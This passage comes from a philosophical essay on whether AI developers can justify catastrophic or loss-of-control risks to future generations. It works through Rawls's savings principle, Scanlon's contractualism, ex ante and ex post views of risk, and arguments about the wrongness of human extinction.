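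Maximin also has an awkward result for saving. The worst place in the table is the first generation, which has 100 units to spend if nobody saves and 96 if everyone does, so maximin favours saving nothing. Rawls later said that the rule mainly supports his principle of basic liberties. For saving, Picchio proposes that the parties use *maximax*, which picks the option with the best possible outcome. Picchio argues that this is reasonable when they can't estimate probabilities, have a lot to gain and don't risk an outcome they could hardly accept. Having 96 units instead of 100 is a small loss to risk for a chance of having 225.

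Maximax also leads Picchio to reject Rawls's steady state. The parties would want every generation to keep saving, because they might live late enough to be far richer than 225. That would make extra wealth matter more in the rich society's decision about AI. But it wouldn't justify risking just institutions to get rich, because people could hardly accept a permanent loss of control.

### Earlier generations didn't comply

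Everyone has ancestors who broke Rawls's principle. Some kept slaves or started wars of conquest, and others built enough nuclear weapons to destroy whole countries. Rawls assumed that everyone would comply with the principles the parties choose, and left what to do about violations to what he called non-ideal theory.

One advantage of this assumption is that a generation inheriting a dangerous world can't use its predecessors' recklessness as an excuse, because its limit on risk depends on what it would have wanted them to do. But the principle gives little guidance on how to share the burden of reducing the danger it inherited.

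The assumption also makes it doubtful that the second repair is a form of reciprocity. A woman who wishes her parents had paid for her schooling has a good reason to pay for her daughter's, but she wouldn't be repaying anyone. Rawls called the exchanges between generations "virtual". Under his principle, people should treat their successors as they would want their predecessors to have treated them, which is closer to the golden rule than to a trade.

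Critics can call this repair ad hoc too, because Rawls added the condition about earlier generations when the original setup gave the wrong result. Others have rebuilt the model differently. Daniel Attas, in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009), argues that the original position can represent a mutual relationship between generations even though none exists in the real world. Brandstedt, in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (2016), reinterprets Rawls's theory to answer the objection that reciprocity does not seem to apply to generations that never overlap.

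Rawls wouldn't have found the charge very damaging, because he openly said that he wanted to define the original position so that it gave the desired solution. The original position helps people who already believe they have duties to posterity work out what those duties are, but it is much less useful against a sceptic who doubts that we have any, since he can reject the condition about earlier generations.

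### Reciprocity as respect

Gentile and Sacconi (2026) try to preserve more of the original idea by separating two kinds of reciprocity in Rawls's work. *Comparative* reciprocity concerns the distribution of benefits and burdens, and most readers link it to actual exchange. *Noncomparative* reciprocity is the mutual respect of free and equal citizens, who maintain institutions that treat each of them as an equal. Gentile and Sacconi are responding to uncertainty caused by climate change and shifting populations, and they don't offer a theory of how much risk is permissible. But noncomparative reciprocity could matter for risk, because it doesn't require future people to give us anything.

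They describe an argument of this second kind by the philosopher Christie Hartley. Citizens of a liberal democracy share a project of living together as free equals, and they recognise a basic inviolability in one another. They expect people not yet born to inherit the project, and know that those people will have the same inviolability. To be faithful to the project, citizens must therefore consider how their decisions will affect the people who will continue it. On this argument, a developer who risks a permanent loss of control betrays a commitment he shares with his fellow citizens, because after such a loss later people could no longer govern themselves.

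It isn't clear how much reciprocity contributes to Hartley's argument. If future people's inviolability is a reason to protect them, a hermit who cooperates with nobody has the same reason not to poison a river that people will drink from in 2200. Hartley's argument also leaves open whether respect for future people permits a 1% risk or only a far smaller one.

Tiziana Andina, whose view Gentile and Sacconi also discuss, thinks reciprocity applies only among contemporaries. She proposes a "vertical justice" in which past, present and future generations form one political community. Future members can't act, but they provide a standard for judging what present members do. Vertical justice doesn't require exchange, but it can guide people only if they accept that they belong to this community.

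### People who may never exist

Rawls's second repair works best for catastrophes that people survive, because someone born into a collapse can say that she would have wanted earlier generations to be more careful. If AI killed everyone in 2040, there would be no one in 2200 who could make that objection.

The parties know that they exist, so they know that no earlier gamble ended humanity. Suppose an earlier generation accepted a 50% chance of extinction to become slightly richer. Everyone born later would owe their life to the gamble's success and might well be richer because of it. If the parties ask only what they would want earlier generations to have done, given that they exist, they have no reason to forbid the gamble. They could instead imagine themselves as people who might never be born, but Rawls refused to include all possible people in the original position. According to the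 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never discussed the non-identity problem when he proposed the savings principle.

Picchio's version has a related difficulty. Under one possible rule, every generation would live as modestly as the first so that the last could be enormously rich. Maximax seems to favour this rule, because the best outcome is to belong to the last generation. Picchio replies that the parties can't imagine being the last generation, since people normally don't know that nobody will come after them. An approaching asteroid would be an exception, and Picchio thinks it would call for a radical revision of Rawls's theory or a new one. But if the parties can't imagine being the last generation, they can't properly assess a decision that might cause extinction, because that decision could make them the last generation.

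If AI caused human extinction in 2040, the people it killed would still have a claim of injustice, because Rawls's ordinary principles protect contemporaries. Rawls would find it harder to explain why the loss of everyone who would have come later is also unjust. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, ask whom we would have treated unjustly if no later people came to exist.

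They also point to the natural duty, in Rawls's theory, to support and promote just institutions. They think a person can have this duty without owing it to anyone in particular. If she could end injustice in a distant country by pressing a button, it seems she should press it, even if she had no special obligation to the people there. Since extinction would destroy every just institution, this duty might count against risking it.

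Schmidt and Barrett see a problem with extending the duty over the whole future. If its aim is to prevent injustice, extinction would fully achieve it, because nobody would be left to suffer any. If its aim is to produce as much justice as possible, we might have to create more people, yet we don't think a large country is more just than a small one merely because it has more citizens. A narrower duty to preserve the just institutions that already exist would avoid both results. It would give a developer a reason not to risk extinction, even though no unborn person could claim the developer's protection.

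## Can the risk be justified to future people without any exchange?

Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they are or when they live. T. M. Scanlon, the American philosopher whose contractualism Kumar uses, lets them know who they are. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. *Reasonable rejection* doesn't depend on what a person can offer or threaten. A woman in a coma can't help or harm a surgeon, but she could reasonably reject a principle that let him practise new operations on her, because of what it would do to her. Likewise, someone born in 2200 could reasonably reject a principle if her objection to it were strong enough, without having to repay or bargain with anyone.

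### Comparing complaints one at a time

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two rules for judging objections to a principle. Under the *individualist restriction*, people may object only for reasons of their own, which concern their well-being, claims or status. They can't add their complaints together or appeal to the total amount of good in the world. Under the *greater burden principle*, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

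*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a bystander who sees a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. She can stop it with a lever, but this will make every passenger late. If the train is long enough, the total inconvenience might outweigh one death. Contractualists instead compare the man's complaint with each passenger's separately. Each passenger would lose far less than he would, so they conclude that the bystander must pull the lever, however many passengers are on board.

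This rule protects the man from the crowd, but it also means that future people can't appeal to their numbers. Curran cites a conservative estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that 100 trillion people are still to come. For a utilitarian, a tiny improvement in so many lives could outweigh almost anything we might do for people today, whereas Scanlon holds that 100 trillion small complaints are no stronger than one.

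### Can someone complain about the policy that created her?

In Campbell and Torpman's collection *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023), Emil Andersson, Gustaf Arrhenius and Tim Campbell trace Scanlon's changing views on the non-identity problem. In 1982 he thought his theory could protect future people in general, but he was less sure about those who would never have been born without the policy that harmed them. By 1998 he treated the problem as a question about when we have wronged someone, not about who can be wronged. In 2021 he suggested, very hesitantly, that the relevant objections belong to anyone in a certain position rather than to particular individuals.

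Kumar had already developed this idea using *standpoints*, the positions that different people could occupy. The couple in his example owed care to whichever child they had, and people today likewise owe care to whoever lives in 2200.

The political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also argued in "Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem" (2016) that Scanlon's theory can protect these people. She thinks we owe a justification to people who will exist, but not to people who merely could exist. Someone may reasonably reject a principle that leaves them with a life barely worth living, even if they would not exist without it.

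Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell agree that standpoints give the right answer when the same number of people will exist whatever we do. But AI would probably change the size of the population. Suppose ten billion people would live to 80 in 2200 without AI, while with AI there would be twenty billion, half living to 100 and half to 40. AI looks like a great benefit if we match the ten billion with the people who live to 100, but a disaster if we match them with the people who live to 40. Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell see no non-arbitrary way to choose between such matchings.

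Always matching people with the worst-off members of the larger group would give people who live to 40 in the example a strong complaint, which seems right. But it would also favour a policy that leads to a billion people living in agony over one that leads to a single person living in very slightly worse agony. Treating "future person" as a single shared standpoint doesn't help, because we would then have to add up or average the welfare of the people who occupy it. Adding could favour an enormous population with lives barely worth living, and averaging would again favour the billion people in agony.

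Scanlon has considered leaving these cases to another part of morality, in which a policy can be wrong simply because it leads to a much worse outcome. Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell reply that if worse outcomes matter in these cases, they must matter in all the others too. Enough late passengers could then outweigh the man on the track, a conclusion Scanlon wanted to avoid.

These are serious problems for a complete theory of population, but they don't affect every judgement about AI. Suppose a collapse leaves three billion people in 2200 instead of ten billion, and even the luckiest survivor is worse off than the unluckiest person would have been without AI. The survivors then have a complaint whichever people from the world without AI we match them with. The matching matters only if some people in the world with AI are better off than some people in the world without it, as they would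 be if AI made the world both richer and more dangerous.

### Frick's vaccines

Developers don't know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so contractualists also need a way to measure complaints about risk. The philosopher Johann Frick addresses this with cases about vaccines, which Rüger (2018) combines into one in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines.

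- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, and one child's luck doesn't affect another's.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000 because of their genes, and we know who they are.

Frick defends *ex ante contractualism*, which holds that the strength of a child's complaint depends on her prospects beforehand. Suppose a healthy life scores 10, a life with one paralysed leg scores 8 and death scores 0. Vaccine 1 gives every child 8, while Vaccine 2 gives every child an expected 9.99. Frick would choose Vaccine 2 because it gives each child better prospects. He would choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, because Vaccine 3 leaves 1,000 known children with no chance of survival.

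Under *ex post contractualism*, we compare the positions in which we expect people to end up. With Vaccine 2, the virus will still kill about 1,000 children and is practically certain to kill at least one. Although we don't know who that child will be, her complaint counts in full, and losing a life is far worse than losing the use of a leg. On the ex post view, we should therefore choose Vaccine 1 over both of the others. Scanlon originally held this view, but Rüger reports that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

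The ex ante view seems right about Vaccine 2, since any parent thinking only of her own child would choose it. But Rüger asks what happens if doctors test the children, find exactly 1,000 whom Vaccine 3 can't help, and then lose the records. Each child again has a 99.9% chance of being helped, so the ex ante view permits Vaccine 3. It would forbid Vaccine 3 if the doctors still had the names, even though the vaccine would fail the same 1,000 children either way.

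In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 people in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, which will disfigure those hostages and leave each with a welfare of 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the weak box, both forms of contractualism require us to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected welfare of about 9.6 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.5 if he fires at the others, so the ex ante view permits him to kill whoever is in the weak box.

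We can't identify anyone who will be born in 2200, so in effect they are all in an opaque box. Suppose a developer knows that his system will eventually ruin the harvests of one small country and kill all its people, who will make up a thousandth of the world's population. If we describe a future person only as someone alive in 2200, she has a one in a thousand chance of dying, which a modest benefit could outweigh. If we describe her as someone born in that country, her death is certain. Defenders of the ex ante view need a reason to use the second description that doesn't depend on knowing who the victims will be.

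Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, attributes the trouble to dependence between people's outcomes. In his example, everyone will lose a finger to a disease unless they are vaccinated, but the vaccine will kill ten people who have a certain gene. Nobody knows who they are. If the population is large enough, vaccination improves everyone's prospects, but it also creates a conflict between the ten people's interests and everyone else's, which the ex ante view ignores. The same is true of the small country. An AI risk that would kill either everyone alive in 2200 or no one would be different, because those people would all have the same interest in avoiding it. Their interests would conflict with those of the earlier people who benefited.

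### When everyone dies or nobody does

The ex post view forbids Vaccine 2 because some child is practically certain to die. This reasoning applies to separate risks, such as those people face on the roads, but not to a single catastrophe that either hits everyone or doesn't happen.

Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, with enough money either to save ten dying patients or to fund AI security research. A hundred million people each face a one in a million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that chance. On average it would save fifty lives, so someone who compared only the total number of lives saved would fund it. But it would lower each person's risk by only one in two million. For someone with 45 years left, that is worth about twelve minutes of life in expectation, while each patient would die without Arthur's help. On the ex ante view, Arthur should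 therefore save the patients.

An ex post contractualist might reply that the research will save about fifty people, whoever they turn out to be. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* explains why this reply fails for dependent risks. Either AI goes rogue or it doesn't, so in Arthur's case either a hundred million people die or nobody does, and there is no outcome in which the research saves fifty. All hundred million have a complaint about dying, but each complaint has only one two-millionth of its full strength, so this view also favors the patients. The forum post *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity) makes the related point that contractualists measure a claim largely by what the individual can expect to gain.

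Arthur is deciding whether to protect people from a risk, whereas AI developers are deciding whether to create one. A complaint too weak to justify taking medicine from dying patients might still be strong enough to justify stopping a company from making a little more money. So we have to compare the later person's complaint with what other people would lose if developers held back.

As in the earlier example, suppose a person born in 2200 gains five years of healthy life if there is no catastrophe and loses 45 if there is one, while a person alive now expects to gain four. Suppose also that in the alternative world, AI's benefits have run out by 2200, so the later person gains nothing. The table compares the strongest complaint against developing AI with the strongest complaint against banning it, in years of healthy life. The last column shows what the ex post view would imply if each of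 ten billion people faced the same danger separately.

| Later person's gain | Chance of catastrophe | Ex ante | Ex post, one shared catastrophe | Ex post, separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1% | Permits: she gains 4.5 | Permits: 0.45 against 4.95 | Forbids: 45 against 5 |
| 5 years | 10% | Permits: she breaks even, others gain 4 | Balanced: 4.5 against 4.5 | Forbids: 45 against 5 |
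| None | 1% | Permits: 0.45 against 4 | Permits: 0.45 against 4 | Forbids: 45 against 4 |
| None | 10% | Forbids, just: 4.5 against 4 | Forbids, just: 4.5 against 4 | Forbids: 45 against 4 |

The ex ante and ex post views nearly agree about a shared catastrophe. For a 1% risk, both measure the complaint as the victim's loss of 45 years multiplied by the 1% chance that there will be any victims. With separate risks, a 1% chance of death for each of ten billion people means about 100 million deaths, so the ex post view counts a victim's loss in full.

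The ex post view could therefore permit an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone alive in 2200, but forbid one that was certain to kill 1% of them. The expected number of deaths is 100 million in both cases. If anything, the first system seems harder to justify, since it might leave nobody to rebuild. A contractualist could reply that the number of victims doesn't matter and that the second system is certain to have some, but this is a surprising reason to prefer risking everyone's life.

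Contractualism is also more permissive than the fair-share version of the test. In the third row of the table, the later person bears a 1% risk and gets nothing for it, and both forms of contractualism allow this because someone else gains more than she expects to lose. Hansson would say that she has no reason to accept a system that only endangers her.

### One gamble or a permission to gamble?

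Discounting each complaint also has unwelcome results outside the debate about AI. In another of Curran's examples, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million inhabitants of a city. A government can either protect the city or pay for treatment that will save one man, Donald. On average, protecting the city would save 5,000 lives, but each inhabitant's complaint is only a two-thousandth as strong as a complaint about certain death. Contractualism therefore seems to favour saving Donald, and Curran admits that this is hard to accept.

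She suggests assessing a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of a single project. A country that protects its cities from volcanoes, floods and earthquakes for long enough can expect to save someone, and that person's complaint counts in full. Curran doesn't think this helps much with catastrophes in the far future, because we can't similarly expect that our efforts to prevent them will save anyone.

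The argument seems stronger against people who create risks. Scanlon's test assesses principles for everyone's conduct, so other developers and later generations could use the same permission. If each use carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, 300 uses carry a 95% chance of at least one. Somebody would then almost certainly lose 45 years, and on the ex post view a gain of five years for someone else couldn't justify that loss. A developer who claims that his own gamble is a one-off needs a principle that permits it without permitting the next 299.

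### People who are never born

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. People who are never born have no complaint, because they have no well-being or status that a principle could affect. The end of civilisation is an impersonal loss unless it distresses someone, such as Scheffler's cancer researcher.

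Finneron-Burns also points out that if each possible person could object to not being born, even people who tried to have as many children as they could would constantly be doing wrong. Every combination of egg and sperm is a possible person, and a couple can have only a few children.

If she is right, an AI that killed everyone in 2040 would wrong billions of people, but the absence of later generations would not make the catastrophe worse. It also seems to follow that it would be permissible for humanity to agree to die out, if everyone freely chose it and nobody suffered.

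In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) deny that contractualism itself excludes claims to exist. They develop part of this argument in their contribution to Campbell and Torpman's collection. Most people think that creating a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it, even though she would otherwise not have existed. If so, it seems arbitrary to deny that creating a happy life can be good for the person who lives it. Many of us are also grateful to the Soviet officers who prevented a nuclear war during false alarms, even though many of us would otherwise never have been born and so would not have been worse off.

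These examples make it plausible that existence can benefit people who exist, but they don't show that someone who is never created has a complaint. Someone born in 2200 can be grateful that her ancestors survived, but if they hadn't, she wouldn't have existed to resent it.

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that causing extinction would wrong people in the past who sacrificed life, limb or livelihood for posterity. In their analogy, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice. If we let humanity die out, we may similarly waste the sacrifices of people who fought wars or fled their homes so that later generations could live better.

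Finneron-Burns replied that any such trust has limits, and that a sacrifice may already have been worthwhile even if humanity ends. A soldier who died to free his country, for example, may have given his grandchildren sixty good years. She also asked who would receive the benefit that extinction would prevent. If humanity would, the benefit seems to be a longer existence for the species, which isn't obviously what matters. If future people would, the argument appears to assume that bringing them into existence benefits them, which many of its opponents deny.

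Kaczmarek and Beard answer that a sacrifice can always become more or less worthwhile, so its worth is never finally settled. How much we owe depends on how much difference we would make to its worth, how much we would have to give up, and whether we are disposed to accept the burden anyway. They assume that a good life is good for the person who lives it, but they attribute a complaint only to the people who made the sacrifices, not to people who never exist.

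This would give developers some reason to avoid extinction, and waiting a few years for safer AI would usually be a much smaller sacrifice than those the dead made. But the dead wanted different things. A doctor who caught a fatal disease while looking for its cure might have wanted AI to find the cure quickly. The argument also assumes that we can wrong people after they die.

Frick thinks we have reason to preserve humanity because our species has value for its own sake, including its shared history, its traditions and the relationships between parents and children. This value may well make extinction worse, but Scanlon's test can't take it into account because it isn't any individual's complaint.

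### Fairness for people who give nothing back

The philosopher Yunmeng Cai has used contractualism to defend fair risk sharing. According to Endörfer, her principle is that people may impose a risk only if they guarantee anyone it harms enough compensation to reasonably reduce the harm. Cai also argues that someone exposed to a risk can reject it if a similar benefit is available at a lower risk. The exposed person can make either demand without endangering or benefiting anyone.

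Endörfer applies this to Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people live in such places, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of injury from falling aircraft parts. Debris takes off Jeb's arm, and it would cost $500,000 to make up for his loss. An airline could guarantee this sum to anyone it injures, or pay all ten million people 50 cents each in advance and give Jeb nothing more.

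Both schemes have the same expected value, so a person who cared only about her average prospects could not reject either. If the airline raised the advance payment to a dollar, she would prefer that scheme. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, as he lies in his field, that he has already had his dollar. Endörfer agrees with Cai that we need something like Cai's guarantee, but objects that ex ante contractualism, which Cai accepts, can't explain why we need it.

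Cai argues that a guarantee would spare people the fear of being injured and left without help. Endörfer thinks the airline could pay a little extra for that fear, which is small when the risk is one in a million. The airline could also pay more to people who dislike uncertainty. Another possible answer is that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. If that duty only covers taking Jeb to hospital, he is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the full $500,000, the ex post view could permit flying too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage of forbidding fewer ordinary activities.

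Endörfer therefore prefers ex post contractualism, which can permit air travel provided that victims like Jeb receive enough compensation. Compensation doesn't work if the debris kills him, so the ex post view would forbid flights over people like Jeb when somebody was almost certain to die and the passengers had nothing comparable to lose. Endörfer accepts this and suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over houses. He would still let ambulances speed, even if they sometimes kill a pedestrian, because more people would die if ambulances had to stop at every red light. The harms are comparable, so he thinks the larger number of deaths can break the tie, though not all contractualists agree.

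Advance compensation for an AI catastrophe resembles the dollar for Jeb. Developers could make people in 2200 richer on average and still do nothing for those who starve after a collapse. Cai's guarantee would require help that survives the collapse, such as the stores of food and seed described earlier. No such guarantee is possible for extinction. Yet Endörfer's ban on foreseeable deaths applies only when the chance that somebody will die is close to one, so it doesn't cover a single 10% gamble with everyone's life. The same view could allow that gamble if the benefits were large enough, while banning a flight path that will kill one farmer.

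People can object to how others treat them as well as to the harm they expect. Suppose a man promises to pay in full for any injury, then points a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger. Endörfer says both forms of contractualism forbid this, because people can reject conduct that is unfair or threatens their autonomy even if they would be compensated. On this basis, someone born in 2200 who has exchanged nothing with earlier people could still object to an arrangement as unfair if it gives them all the benefits of AI and leaves her only the danger, however small.

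### Which AI risks could she reject?

Suppose a company skips a week of safety tests so that it can release a better office assistant sooner, and this adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a collapse in 2200. A person born then would gain five years of healthy life from AI if all went well and lose 45 if it didn't, so the added risk reduces her expected healthy life by about 18 days. If the company had run the tests, its customers would have waited a week longer for slightly faster paperwork. She could reasonably reject the company's decision on either form of contractualism, and on Cai's principle too, because a similar benefit was available at a lower risk.

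Now suppose the system designs cancer drugs, and a known patient will die this week without one, losing perhaps twenty years of life. His complaint is far stronger than hers, and the test doesn't let us add hers to the billions of others like it. It therefore favours releasing the system, even though many people would say the danger to so many others should at least make us hesitate. Some philosophers allow weaker complaints to be added together if they are close enough in strength to the one they oppose, but 18 days is far less than twenty years. Curran argues that even these theories give little support to reducing remote risks for future people.

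A permanent loss of control is harder to judge. Endörfer's account of personal reasons includes a person's claims and status as well as her welfare, so someone who lived comfortably under AI could still complain that she had no say in how she lived. She could probably reject a 10% risk of this if the only gain was more wealth for people who were already rich. But if AI would also save the cancer patient, contractualists would have to decide whether losing self-government for life is a greater burden than dying twenty years early, and the greater burden principle doesn't specify how to compare the two.

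If Finneron-Burns is right, only the people killed by an extinction before 2200 would have a complaint against it. Their complaints would be enough to forbid a reckless launch, but developers could satisfy everyone now alive and still cause human extinction.

The result also depends on whose estimate of the risk we use. If someone alive now expects to gain four years from AI, while a later person gains nothing and would lose 45 years in a catastrophe, the later person can reject any risk above about 9%. Ord's estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI is above that limit, while the tournament experts' estimate of 3% for extinction is below it. Neither figure is exactly the risk to someone born in 2200. Even if one were, the developer and the person he endangers could both accept Scanlon's account of reasonable rejection and still disagree about whether she could reject the risk.
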